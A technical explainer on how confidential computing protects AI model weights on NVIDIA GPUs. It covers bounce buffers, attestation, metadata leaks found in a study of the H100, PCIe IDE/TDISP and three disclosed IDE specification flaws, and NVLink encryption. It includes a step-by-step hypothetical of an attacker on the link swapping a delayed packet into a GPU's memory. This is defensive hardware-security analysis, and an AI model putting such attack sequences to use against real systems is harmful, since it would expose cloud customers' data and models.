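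If each PCIe packet carried 512 bytes, an analyser on the slot would record the matrix as about 262,000 packets. The packet headers would still be readable, because the VM encrypts the data before the hardware divides it into packets. They would show where in the bounce buffer the GPU was reading and how much it read. The Hermes attack also needs the contents of kernels, commands and weights, so it would fail if the software encrypts all of these. (IDE, the PCIe standard's own encryption, works on the packets themselves and could make the bounce buffer unnecessary.)

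*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the weights are in plaintext once they reach an H100's memory. That memory is inside the GPU's package, and probing it would take the kind of physical attack that NVIDIA excludes from its threat model. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell has memory chips outside the package, and NVIDIA (2025) states in its August release notes that this card encrypts traffic between the GPU and those chips.

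A program running on the GPU also cannot copy the weights out unencrypted. According to Gu and colleagues, once one of the GPU's compute engines has accessed the protected region, the hardware blocks that engine from all other memory. Data can leave only through an engine that encrypts it.

The need for a bounce buffer prevents some common forms of direct memory access. NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly, as incompatible with confidential computing. Gradients for another server would therefore have to return to the VM first, and software there would have to encrypt them again for the network. Programs also cannot register ordinary VM memory for the GPU to read directly.

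### Counters and long-lived keys

The message counter that prevents replay is part of a 96-bit value called the initialization vector (IV). Each copy engine can serve several queues of work, called channels. The channels share the engine's keys, but each has its own pair of IVs, one for each direction.

If two channels that share a key both started their IV counters at one, they would encrypt different data with the same key and IV, which would make AES-GCM unsafe. To prevent this, part of the IV presumably identifies the channel, leaving fewer bits for the counter.

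That might also explain why NVIDIA's notes for the first general release of confidential computing on the H100 list running out of IVs as a known issue (NVIDIA, 2024). A counter that used all 96 bits would allow about 8 × 10²⁸ messages, far more than any GPU could send. When the IVs run out, transfers fail and the customer has to restart the VM, which is inconvenient but safer than continuing with repeated values.

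Replacing the keys would avoid the problem, but that first release could not do so while the VM was running. By August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur were describing automatic key replacement as part of NVIDIA's software. But in release notes from the same month, NVIDIA states that key rotation does not work on Blackwell GPUs or in Protected PCIe, the mode for eight Hopper GPUs, and warns that an attacker could collect ciphertext and try to break it or the key.

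The size of this risk depends on how much data one key encrypts. If AES itself is sound, encrypting n blocks of 16 bytes gives an eavesdropper an advantage of at most about

n²/2¹²⁹

in distinguishing the ciphertext from random data. Loading 17.5 GB of weights takes about 1.1 billion blocks, for an advantage of around 2 × 10⁻²¹. A PCIe Gen 5 link that sent 64 GB/s in one direction for a whole year under a single key would bring it to about 1 in 43,000. Even then, the eavesdropper could not read the weights, only detect a slight statistical difference. A better reason to change keys is that a key stolen in some other way would decrypt less of the recorded traffic.

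### The register firewall

Encrypting the link would achieve little if the host could read the plaintext directly from the GPU. A CPU normally controls a PCIe device through base address registers (BARs), which make parts of the device available at addresses that the CPU can read and write. On an ordinary H100, an administrator can use the BARs to change the GPU's settings and read its memory.

In confidential mode, a firewall on the GPU blocks the host from accessing protected memory. The BAR0 decoupler also blocks most of the control registers, leaving a few accessible for managing the card. NVIDIA does not publish a full list of the registers or their functions. Gu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that behaved like a hostile host and read the H100's entire 16 MB control area, four bytes at a time. That took about 4.2 million reads in each mode.

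| Result of a read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues say the decoupler hides 99.78 per cent of control registers. That overstates the change, because most of the addresses already returned errors in ordinary mode. The number of non-zero values is a more useful comparison, and it fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. A zero may mean that the firewall blocked the register, that the address is unused, or that the register contains zero.

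The 1,042 remaining fields may hold harmless information such as the card's temperature, but outsiders cannot confirm this. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain what the fields do and why the host needs them. The test only read registers, so it does not show which ones a host can still change.

NVIDIA also disables the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode, because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. A separate developer mode leaves the counters on, along with the encryption and bounce buffers.

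### Attestation before the first workload

A signed SPDM exchange proves little unless the customer can trust the GPU's signature and firmware, which attestation lets the customer check. During manufacture, NVIDIA puts a unique secret key into each GPU's fuses. When the GPU starts, it derives a second key, the attestation key, from this secret key and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware should produce a different attestation key.

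A program called the verifier, which can run inside the confidential VM, then checks the GPU.

1. It collects a chain of five certificates. The first two, for the attestation key and the device's identity, come from the GPU. The other three come from the driver and lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate.
2. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one. It then checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
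3. It requests the attestation report and checks the signature. The report has 64 records containing hashes of firmware and settings, along with the versions of the driver and the GPU's boot firmware.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of acceptable hashes for those versions and compares them with the report. Any mismatch means that the GPU has failed.

The verifier's result is only as trustworthy as the VM it runs in, so a remote customer also needs evidence about the VM. Asad and Grunseid describe a combined check on an Intel system that uses a signed TDX report on the VM and a separate report from the GPU. They write that the GPU releases its session keys only after this check succeeds.

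NVIDIA's own documents give a different order. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the SPDM key exchange comes before attestation and that CUDA programs can run only after attestation succeeds. The driver refuses all work until a setting called the GPU-Ready bit is turned on, which NVIDIA says either its attestation software or the user can do.

A customer could therefore skip attestation by setting the bit manually and starting work on an unchecked GPU, although the traffic would still use session keys. Developer mode sets the bit automatically. A GPU in that mode fails attestation, but a customer who never ran the check might not notice that its performance counters were available.

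### Six data paths under test

Gu and colleagues also examined what a hostile host could learn or change at runtime. Their server had two AMD EPYC processors and eight H100 GPUs. Its confidential mode did not support several GPUs in one VM, so they assigned a single GPU to each of two VMs protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. One VM ran NVIDIA driver 550 with CUDA 12.4, and the other ran driver 570 with CUDA 12.8.

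They monitored the drivers and intercepted calls to OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA uses. They also inspected the shared memory from the hypervisor, where a hostile operator would be. They found six paths between the VM and the GPU.

| Data path | What was exposed | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Message headers and queue positions | Identify some commands; reorder, repeat or skip them |
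| Small transfers through the same processor | Differences in timing | Tell large transfers from small ones |
| Reports of memory faults | A pointer that moves with each new report | Learn when a fault occurs |
| Unified virtual memory | Queue positions and completion signals during setup | Observe the setup and try to redirect it |
| Erasing freed memory | Commands and completion signals | Observe erasures and fake the signals |
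| CUDA, which carries weights and kernels | Unknown | Unknown |

The first path carries commands from the driver through queues in shared memory. Gu and colleagues used the codes for 1,588 command types to interpret the traffic they intercepted. The body of each command and reply was encrypted, but the headers were not. When a message took up more than one slot in the queue, an observer could identify the command with high accuracy from the number of slots.

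The positions of the next messages to read and write were also in plaintext, and the host could change them. Gu and colleagues conclude that this could make the GPU run commands out of order, repeat them or miss them, but they do not report making a GPU execute commands in the wrong order. If this channel uses counters as the copy engines do, a repeated or reordered command should fail its tag check, and the attacker could only disrupt the channel. It would take an experiment to settle this.

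On the second path, the researchers logged 4,394 transfers over the life of a VM: 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because sending the command took most of it, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host that timed the commands might therefore infer the size of a transfer, though not its contents.

The researchers collected these times by monitoring the driver, and a host watching from outside might get a less precise signal. The transfers were also much too small to be the weights of a large model. Even at 4,096 bytes each, they would have totaled 18 MB, while one GPU's share of the 70-billion-parameter model is 17.5 GB. The researchers suggest making all commands take the same time or adding random delays.

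Memory faults happen when, for example, a program uses an invalid address. Reports of these faults are encrypted, but the host can see a pointer move when one arrives. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because faults are rare.

Unified virtual memory lets a program use the same addresses for data in host memory and GPU memory, and moves the data between them when needed. In confidential mode, the driver first sends SEC2 signed but unencrypted commands that set up 16 pairs of channels, whose queues are inside the GPU's protected memory. Later commands to those channels are encrypted. During this setup, an attacker could try to redirect SEC2 to a different list of commands, but SEC2 should reject any without a valid signature.

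The signals from SEC2 have weaker protection because SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it. When the driver frees GPU memory, SEC2 overwrites the contents and reports completion through a plaintext value in shared memory. A host could change that value, and the driver might then treat the memory as erased before SEC2 has finished. This would probably affect only data left over within the same VM, because the GPU wipes its memory and deletes the session keys at a reset.

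These results contradict some broad descriptions of the system. *Confidential LLM Inference* describes all command buffers as encrypted, and Nertney and Mandakolathur write that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU "must be encrypted". Gu and colleagues observed some commands that were signed but not encrypted, and some signals that had no protection.

### The path that carries the weights

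Although headers, timing and signals are exposed, Gu and colleagues did not recover any weights, prompts or session keys from the traffic. They write in their slides that the system secures bulk data, "but not always the context around it".

Gu and colleagues have the least evidence about the bulk data. Weights, kernel code and the settings for each kernel launch travel through CUDA, and the relevant software is closed-source. They monitored OpenSSL and found that CUDA obtained keys for both the copy engines and SEC2. This fits NVIDIA's account of encrypted transfers, but it does not prove that CUDA encrypts every item that needs protection. They label their description of the remaining steps "reasoned speculation" and mark the path's confidentiality and integrity as unknown.

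A more direct test would be to load a known model in confidential mode while a PCIe analyser records the traffic, then search the recording for the model's weights and kernels. A match would reveal a serious flaw, and the absence of one would support NVIDIA's claim, although the search could miss small items such as launch settings. Gu and colleagues monitored software and memory and did not use an analyser.

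The study also covers only the H100. The driver code suggests that SEC2 can take over startup work on Blackwell GPUs that another processor does on Hopper, so Blackwell may not have exactly the same weaknesses. Both generations still used bounce buffers with driver 590, which is newer than the two driver versions tested.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team before publication, but their paper does not mention a reply. None of them appears in the 2025 or 2026 entries of NVIDIA's public list of people who have reported flaws, in the version from 30 August 2026. NVIDIA does not appear to have published a response or a security fix tied to the study. It may regard the exposed metadata as an acceptable part of the design, or have made changes without announcing them.

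Gu and colleagues note that earlier drivers signed memory-erasure commands with a key also used for other work, while newer versions reserve two keys for erasure. They do not link this change to their report. The commands remain readable because the driver only signs them with one of the new keys, and the other, which could encrypt them, was still unused.

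## How does the PCIe standard's own encryption work, and what flaws has it had?

The PCIe standard's own encryption is called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). The hardware at each end of a link encrypts and authenticates the packets. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains the standard, introduced IDE as an addition to version 5.0 and included it in version 6.0. NVIDIA's confidential mode instead encrypts data in software before placing it in the bounce buffer. TDISP, a companion protocol to IDE, lets a device read and write a confidential VM's private memory over an encrypted link, so the VM no longer needs a bounce buffer.

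### Setting up the keys

The link's keys have to reach both the GPU and the root port, where the GPU's PCIe path enters the CPU, without the hypervisor being able to read them. Intel's guide for PCIe device makers (Intel, 2023) describes how a host security manager that the confidential VM trusts works with another security manager inside the device to do this. On Intel systems, the TDX module, the software that also isolates confidential VMs, does most of the host's part.

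1. The hypervisor asks the host's security manager to open an SPDM session with the device. The hypervisor carries the messages to and from a mailbox on the device, but once the session has keys, it carries only ciphertext.
2. The host's security manager collects the device's certificate and firmware measurements for the VM to check later.
3. It sends the link keys to the device through the SPDM session and loads the same keys into the root port.
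4. It tells the device to start using the keys. The connection counts as secure only when both ends have all their keys and encryption is on.

The standard calls this protected connection a stream. Each stream has separate keys for the two directions and for three classes of packet: writes, which get no reply; reads and other requests that need a reply; and the completions that answer them. That makes six keys, compared with 44 in NVIDIA's own scheme on the H100. The ports can also hold a second set of keys, and a bit in each packet shows which set the receiver should use, so the host can replace the keys while traffic continues.

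### Which parts of a packet stay readable

IDE encrypts a packet before the link checksum is added, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025). IDE's authentication tags are 96 bits long, so a blind guess has about a 1 in 7.9 × 10²⁸ chance of being right.

AES-GCM can authenticate data without encrypting it, and IDE uses this for packet headers, which switches have to read. A memory packet is protected as follows.

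| Part of the packet | Can an observer read it? | Does the tag expose a change? |
|---|---|---|
| IDE prefix, with the stream number and the mark for trusted packets | Yes | Yes |
| Packet type, length, sender and request tag | Yes | Yes |
| Memory address | Yes, unless partial header encryption hides some of it | Yes |
| Payload, such as weights | No | Yes |

A read request has no payload, so basic IDE encrypts nothing in it. Partial header encryption, an option PCI-SIG added in version 6.0, encrypts some header fields of memory requests but leaves those needed for routing unencrypted. Both ends of the link have to support it.

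IDE also uses message counters to prevent replay, but it needs a separate counter for each class of packet because PCIe allows some packets to overtake others. For example, a write may pass a read request that is waiting in a switch. With a single counter, this normal reordering would look like tampering.

A failed check takes the stream out of its secure state, and the host then has to set up the stream again. An attacker who can damage one packet can therefore interrupt the GPU's work, and the standard does not require protection against this kind of denial of service.

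### Encryption through a switch

IDE can encrypt traffic link by link or end to end. With link encryption, a switch between the CPU and the GPU decrypts each packet and encrypts it again for the next link. A tap on the wires records only ciphertext, but malicious firmware in the switch might read or change the weights while they are in plaintext.

In end-to-end encryption, which the standard calls selective IDE, only the root port and the GPU have the keys. The switch reads the header and forwards the payload still encrypted. A compromised switch could delay or drop packets, but it could not read the payload or alter it unnoticed. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that any switch on the path has to support this forwarding, which they call IDE flow-through.

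The sender chooses a stream for each packet. It first looks for an end-to-end stream assigned to the packet's address or destination device, then for a default end-to-end stream, and then for link encryption. If it finds none of these, it sends the packet in plaintext, so turning on IDE does not by itself guarantee that every packet is encrypted.

Two devices can also exchange protected data, which matters for servers without NVLink. They can send it through the CPU, which decrypts each packet from one stream and re-encrypts it for the other, or they can set up a direct stream. In principle, a direct stream could restore the transfers between GPUs and network cards that NVIDIA's bounce-buffer mode does not allow, but the VM would then have to trust the network card too.

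### Admitting a GPU to a confidential VM

IDE encrypts the link but does not control who uses it. An ordinary VM's packets may travel over the same encrypted stream as a confidential VM's, and Intel describes SPDM and IDE as general features that an operating system may already offer. If the host's operating system manages the keys, IDE can protect against a physical tap but not against a hostile host.

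TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) adds the missing control. It manages device interfaces, each of which may be a whole GPU or a share of one. An interface has four possible states.

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unlocked | The hypervisor can configure the interface, which has no duty to protect confidential data |
| Locked | The settings are fixed while the VM checks the device, and direct memory access is off |
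| Running | The VM and the device can exchange trusted packets |
| Error | A security-relevant setting has changed or a check has failed, so trusted access stops |

The hypervisor configures the interface, and the host's security manager then tells the device to lock it. The lock can also block firmware updates, so that nobody can replace the firmware after the VM has checked it. The VM then examines the device's certificate, its firmware measurements and a report of the locked settings. If they meet its policy, the VM accepts the interface and starts it.

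The device has to watch for changes from then on. For example, according to a message in the Linux mailing-list thread *RFC PATCH 19/30 vfio/pci*, the interface enters the error state if the host clears the setting that lets the device start transfers or the one that lets it answer memory requests. In the error state, the device must not expose the VM's data.

Packets from a trusted environment are marked with the T bit. The authentication tag covers this bit, so a switch cannot set it undetected. Before the GPU allows access to an interface's protected memory, it checks that the interface is running, the packet arrived on the right stream, the T bit is set and the address is within the permitted range. A request from the hypervisor would fail because its T bit is 0, even if it arrived over an encrypted link. The GPU must also set the T bit on its own requests when it reads or writes host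 memory for the VM.

The T bit marks a packet's origin but doesn't show whether the target memory is private or shared. Intel therefore warns device makers not to cache both kinds of data together unless the cache labels them. The VM also has to trust the security manager for the whole device, even if the VM uses only one of the device's interfaces. If several customers share a GPU, a flaw in that manager could affect all of them.

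### Direct access to private memory

With TDISP, the GPU can fetch the earlier example's 134 MB weight matrix directly from the VM's private memory.

1. The GPU sends a read request with the T bit set.
2. The IOMMU checks that this GPU may read that part of the VM's memory. Intel's TDX module controls the relevant address tables, while AMD's system also keeps a secure table of trusted devices.
3. The CPU fetches the weights and decrypts them with the VM's memory key.
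4. The root port encrypts each completion with the link key.
5. The GPU checks the authentication tag, decrypts the payload and stores the weights.

The weights are briefly in plaintext inside the CPU, which the VM already trusts. Software no longer has to encrypt each transfer or make the extra copy. Gu and colleagues point out another advantage over bounce buffers, which require developers to decide which data needs protection, and developers may miss some. For example, they found queue positions left in plaintext on the H100.

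Direct access also creates a problem, because PCIe writes get no reply. Suppose the GPU writes its results to private memory, but the host has removed that page from the IOMMU's tables and hides the error. PCIe has no general way for the VM to detect a single missing write, so the VM would assume the write had succeeded and go on using the old data. Yilun, a developer writing in the same mailing-list thread in June 2025, raised this case as a reason not to let the host remove pages while an interface is running.

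### Hardware support and actual use

NVIDIA markets its Blackwell GPUs as capable of TEE-I/O, an industry term for extending a confidential VM's protection to devices in this way. TEE-I/O also requires support from the CPU, the GPU's firmware and driver, the server's firmware, the hypervisor, the VM's operating system and any PCIe switch on the path.

Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. In 2025, Intel said its Xeon 6 processors supported TDX Connect, but it expected operating systems and devices to be ready only later that year. In a December 2025 security advisory, Intel (2025) still described the first production release as upcoming, probably with version 2.1 of the TDX module. The specification for how a VM and hypervisor communicate under TDX 2.0, which covers TDX Connect, was still a draft when Intel (2026) updated it in February.

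According to Gu and colleagues, Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, included initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication, and developers planned further trusted I/O features for later versions. An administrator using Linux 6.19 might therefore be able to turn on IDE but still be unable to give a GPU direct access to a confidential VM's memory.

According to Gu and colleagues' reading of the release notes, NVIDIA's driver 590 supports only bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur present TDISP with IDE as one of two ways to connect a GPU to a confidential VM, but they describe the design and don't show that customers could use it with that driver. Later drivers and Linux versions may support more of this design. A product described as "TEE-I/O capable" may still use bounce buffers, so a customer who needs direct access should check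 the release notes for every component.

### Three flaws in the specification

On 9 December 2025, PCI-SIG and the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies handle security flaws, disclosed three weaknesses in IDE. Intel employees Arie Aharon, Makaram Raghunandan, Scott Constable and Shalini Sharma had found them. The flaws are in the specification, so a manufacturer could follow it correctly and still build a vulnerable product.

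These flaws allow a receiver to accept a packet that a trusted sender encrypted, but at the wrong time or for the wrong purpose. None of them breaks AES-GCM or reveals a key.

CVE-2025-9612, Forbidden IDE Reordering, involves a missing check on the order of packets. Each class of packet has its own counter, which exposes reordering within that class, so the gap probably lies between classes. For example, a GPU might write its results to the VM's memory and then answer a read request from the CPU with the status "finished". PCIe's ordering rules normally ensure that the results arrive first. If an attacker holds back the write and lets the answer through, both packets could still pass their own counter checks, and the VM would read old data from memory and treat it as the new results.

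CVE-2025-9614, Delayed Posted Redirection, can occur when a device moves from one trusted VM to another. The host sets up an IDE stream once for each device but can assign the device's interfaces to different VMs over time. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) explains that the specification gave too little guidance on changing keys and clearing old packets when the host reassigns an interface. A write from the previous VM's session might therefore still be in transit with a valid tag and take effect in the next VM's session.

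The remaining flaw, CVE-2025-9613 (Completion Timeout Redirection), involves the tag that matches a completion to its read request. A device waits only a limited time for a completion. If that time runs out and the device reuses the tag, a late completion for the old request can look like the completion for the new one.

### A late completion, packet by packet

The sequence below applies the order of events in Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification documentation* (2025) to a GPU loading weights. The attacker controls an interposer or a switch on the path. The request tag and counter values are examples, and nobody has reported this sequence on a real GPU.

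| Step | What happens on the link | What the GPU does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The GPU requests block A with request tag 7 | Waits for an answer |
| 2 | The CPU encrypts block A using counter value 41, and the attacker holds the completion | Still expects completion 41 |
| 3 | Nothing arrives | Gives up on the request and frees tag 7 |
| 4 | The GPU requests block B, again with tag 7 | Waits for block B |
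| 5 | The attacker releases the completion with block A | Finds that counter 41 and the authentication tag are correct, and stores block A in place of block B |
| 6 | The CPU's completion with block B arrives, using counter value 42 | Has no open request with tag 7, so it treats the completion as unexpected |

The counter does not catch the late completion because it still arrives in order. The attacker also has to hold back every later completion on that stream, or the GPU would receive number 42 before number 41 and the check would fail.

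Neither check proves that the completion answers the current request rather than an earlier one with the same request tag. The authentication tag proves only that the CPU sent block A and that nobody changed it, and the request tag shows only that the completion matches an open request.

One such swap would probably do little damage to a large model. A 512-byte completion holds 256 weights in a 16-bit format, and the swapped-in weights would all have normal values, unlike a weight with a flipped exponent bit. The swap could matter more if the completion contained kernel code or a memory address.

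TDISP might stop the sequence at step 3. Intel's guide for device makers requires a running interface to enter the error state if a read times out and any recovery attempts fail. The attack would then depend on what the GPU does during recovery, for example whether it repeats the read with the same request tag.

The same problem can occur when the CPU reads from a device. A root port may send reads for several VMs, so a late completion for one VM might match another VM's request. AMD's description of the flaw mentions completions that reach the wrong security context. This could expose one customer's data to another, whereas the example above only corrupts one customer's data.

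### Affected products and severity

Intel lists Xeon 6 processors with P-cores (its high-performance cores) and the Xeon 6700P-B and 6500P-B series as affected. AMD believes that its EPYC 9005 and EPYC Embedded 9005 processors may be affected. The CERT Coordination Center lists NVIDIA, Dell, F5 and Keysight as not affected, but gives no reasons. It lists the status of 19 other organisations as unknown, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

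The published severity scores differ widely on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. Intel gives scores under two versions of CVSS, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025) and its entries for *CVE-2025-9613* and *CVE-2025-9614* give higher scores.

| Flaw | Intel and AMD, CVSS 4.0 | Intel, CVSS 3.1 | INCIBE, CVSS 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| CVE-2025-9613 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
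| CVE-2025-9614 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 6.5 |

Different assumptions about the attacker explain much of the gap. Intel assumes a difficult attack that requires local access and high privileges. Tenable's *CVE-2025-9613* (2025) shows that the 6.5 was calculated for an easy attack over a network that requires no privileges. That seems unrealistic, because the CERT Coordination Center describes the attacker as having physical or low-level access to the PCIe link.

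The low scores can also mislead customers of confidential computing. CVSS lowers a score when the attacker needs high privileges, but a hostile cloud operator already has those privileges and can open the server too. IDE and TDISP are meant to protect against this attacker. PCI-SIG warned that the flaws could let an attacker breach the isolation between trusted environments (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

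### Corrections and the risk to GPUs

PCI-SIG issued a draft change, "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement", which is due to become part of versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the standard. Manufacturers can also apply it to version 5 systems. The CERT Coordination Center told manufacturers to follow the corrected standard and users to install firmware updates as they appear. It also warned that operating systems and applications may not detect an attack, because IDE works below them in the hardware.

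Patches lagged behind the correction to the standard. On 10 December 2025, Cybersecurity Help listed a patch as available but only advised installing the vendor's update. AMD's notice from the day before listed no update, and AMD was waiting for more details from PCI-SIG. Intel published guidance for all three flaws. For Delayed Posted Redirection, it also recommended moving to the first production release of TDX Connect, which was not yet available.

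Cybersecurity Help's *Insufficient technical documentation in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification* reported no known public exploit for the timeout flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of the reordering flaw as of 11 December 2025, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025). None of the advisories describes an attack on a GPU, and nobody appears to have demonstrated one.

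The flaws should not affect a GPU that relies only on bounce buffers, which do not depend on IDE. With bounce buffers, an authentication tag covers a whole encrypted message, which may span many PCIe packets, so the tag would no longer match if an attacker swapped one packet's payload for another. This may be why the CERT Coordination Center lists NVIDIA as not affected, though NVIDIA may also have built the missing checks into its hardware. Whether it did will matter more once customers use GPUs with direct access to private memory, because the weights on the link will then depend on IDE for protection.

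## Is traffic between GPUs over NVLink encrypted?

Whether NVLink traffic is encrypted depends on the GPU generation and on whether the customer uses confidential computing. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs send NVLink traffic in plaintext when confidential computing is off. The table covers the case where it is on, as of late 2026.

| System | NVLink traffic between GPUs | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100 or H200 GPUs | Plaintext | In use |
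| Eight B200 or B300 GPUs | Encrypted | In use |
| Rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs | Unclear | Confidential mode announced in October 2026 |
| Rack of 72 Rubin GPUs | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | Rack in production, confidential mode apparently still to come |

### Hopper and Protected PCIe

NVIDIA originally planned to encrypt NVLink traffic on Hopper too. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its Protected PCIe verification software explains that NVLinks and NVSwitches are normally outside the trust boundary, so a GPU has to encrypt data before sending it to another GPU. On Hopper, the copy engines do this, and they also handle encrypted transfers over PCIe.

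A firewall in each GPU keeps other GPUs out of its protected memory, so transfers between GPUs are indirect. Gu and colleagues describe what such a transfer would involve.

1. The sending GPU encrypts the data with a key that it shares with the receiving GPU.
2. It puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, in the small part of its memory that other GPUs can reach.
3. The receiving GPU copies the ciphertext over NVLink.
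4. It decrypts the data into its own protected memory.

The extra steps take time. They are also awkward for programs that read or write another GPU's memory in the middle of a computation, because the data would have to go through a copy engine first. NVIDIA cites the added latency and constraints as reasons for a different approach.

That approach is Protected PCIe, which NVIDIA made generally available for eight-GPU H100 and H200 servers with driver 570. The CPU and the GPUs still encrypt everything they exchange through bounce buffers, but the GPUs send each other plaintext over NVLink. The mode relies instead on one customer having the whole NVLink network. All eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches go to a single confidential VM, and the customer's attestation check covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

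A Hopper customer therefore can't have a confidential VM with two or four GPUs. Either every GPU on the server is in ordinary confidential mode, with at most one per VM, or all eight are in Protected PCIe mode and belong to the same VM. NVIDIA supports Protected PCIe mode only on air-cooled servers and only with NCCL as the communication library. It also rules out direct transfers between GPUs over PCIe, which would bypass the encrypted path through the CPU.

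### Which attackers Protected PCIe stops

Protected PCIe blocks most of the easier attacks on a multi-GPU server, because these go through PCIe, host memory or another tenant's GPU. It gives much less protection against an attacker who gains access to the NVLink network.

| Attacker | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Someone with a PCIe tap, or a hostile hypervisor | Gets only ciphertext for weights, prompts and answers |
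| Another customer on the same server | Has no GPU on the NVLink network |
| Someone who installs altered NVSwitch firmware | Attestation should expose the change |
| Someone who exploits a flaw in approved NVSwitch firmware | Might read or change plaintext |
| Someone with an NVLink tap | Can read plaintext, and might change it with suitable hardware |

In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked whether a physical attack could compromise NVLink data in this mode. A respondent, apparently on NVIDIA's staff, replied that it could, and listed some of the obstacles to tapping NVLink described earlier. The respondent described the design as an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security", made to meet customer demand.

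The reply's claim that NVLink analysers were hard to get was only an assumption. If an attacker altered a gradient in transit between two GPUs, no check would fail, because plaintext traffic has no keyed authentication tag.

An NVLink tap would record only activations during tensor-parallel inference, but it could expose the weights during fully sharded training. A company might therefore reasonably accept Protected PCIe for serving a model but not for training it.

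### When NVLink encryption reached customers

In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode that also encrypts NVLink traffic and allows up to eight GPUs in one confidential VM. Customers could not use it yet. According to NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580, from the same month, Blackwell was temporarily limited to one GPU per confidential VM.

Another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace [sic] NVLink encryption?*, shows the gap. A user had created a confidential VM with eight GPUs and found that NVLink did not appear. Someone replied that an upcoming release would support the B200, and the user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems were working with driver 590 and "full NVLink encryption". This is one customer's report, and the customer may have seen only that NVLink worked with confidential mode on.

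Later evidence supports it. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* (2026) summarises a company's announcement that it had put encrypted GPU-to-GPU communication into production on 3 March 2026. By June, Asad and Grunseid had run inference and training on eight B200s with driver 595. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) lists the B200 and B300 as supporting NVLink encryption with up to eight GPUs, and gives test results for the B300 with the same driver.

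None of this is an independent security test. Asad and Grunseid state that they took the protection as given and measured only its effect on performance. They found that transfers between GPUs became slower when confidential mode was on, which encryption should cause, but slower traffic could still contain plaintext. To check, a researcher would have to record the signals on an NVLink or inspect the data inside a switch.

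As on Hopper, customers may be unable to rent part of a server. NVIDIA's confidential containers software runs each group of containers in its own confidential VM, and its *Release Notes* require all GPUs in a multi-GPU setup to belong to one VM. Its *Supported Platforms* lists the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card without NVLink, for single-GPU use only. On a server with four of those cards, each confidential VM would get one card, and software would have to carry any data between the cards.

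### Where the keys are and what the switch can read

On Blackwell, the NVLink hardware, not the copy engines, appears to do the encryption. According to a reply in the *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* thread, NVLink has circuits that encrypt and decrypt at close to the link's full speed. Measurements by Asad and Grunseid are consistent with this. They tested transfers by the copy engines and transfers in which the GPU's compute units read and wrote another GPU's memory directly. Both worked with confidential mode on, and the second kind would not pass through a copy engine.

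We can't tell from this which chips have the keys. Every packet in an eight-GPU server passes through an NVSwitch, so two designs are possible, like the two ways of running PCIe encryption through a switch.

| Question | Keys at both ends of each link | Keys only in the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone on the wires read the data? | No | No |
| Can a compromised switch read it? | Yes | No |
| Can the switch add up gradients? | Yes | No, with AES-GCM |
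| Can the switch copy one packet to several GPUs? | Yes | Only if those GPUs share a key |

NVIDIA's description of its general security model suggests the second design, because NVIDIA places the switches outside the trust boundary and writes that the destination GPU should decrypt the data. Gu and colleagues likewise expect each pair of GPUs to need its own keys. Eight GPUs form 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs, which would need 56 keys if each direction had its own.

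However, that description of the security model covers encryption by the copy engines, and NVIDIA may have changed the design when it moved encryption into the link. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur shows NVLink as encrypted without explaining where the keys are or whether the switch decrypts anything. A Blackwell switch probably handles only ciphertext, but NVIDIA has not published enough for customers to be sure.

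### Why in-switch summing stops working

NVSwitches do part of the summing for an all-reduce and also support multicast, in which a GPU sends one packet and the switch copies it to several other GPUs. Both functions reduce traffic but conflict with encryption between pairs of GPUs.

Multicast fails because GPU 0 encrypts a packet for GPU 1 with a key that GPU 2 does not have. A key shared by all eight GPUs would solve this, but no two GPUs could then use the same counter value with that key. A valid authentication tag would also prove only that some member of the group sent the packet, not which one.

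Summing fails because AES-GCM does not preserve addition. Suppose that GPU 0 has the number 5 and encrypts it with the keystream value 9, while GPU 1 has 3 and uses 6. Encryption flips the bits of the number wherever the keystream has a 1:

5 ⊕ 9 = 12

3 ⊕ 6 = 5

A switch that added the two encrypted numbers would get 17. Removing the first keystream from 17 gives 24, removing the second gives 23, and removing both gives 30, but the right answer is 8. The sum would also lack a valid authentication tag. Other schemes make the correct sum recoverable by adding a secret number to each value, and the receiver then subtracts the total of the secrets. That works for fixed-size whole numbers but not directly for floating-point gradients, and nothing suggests that NVLink uses it.

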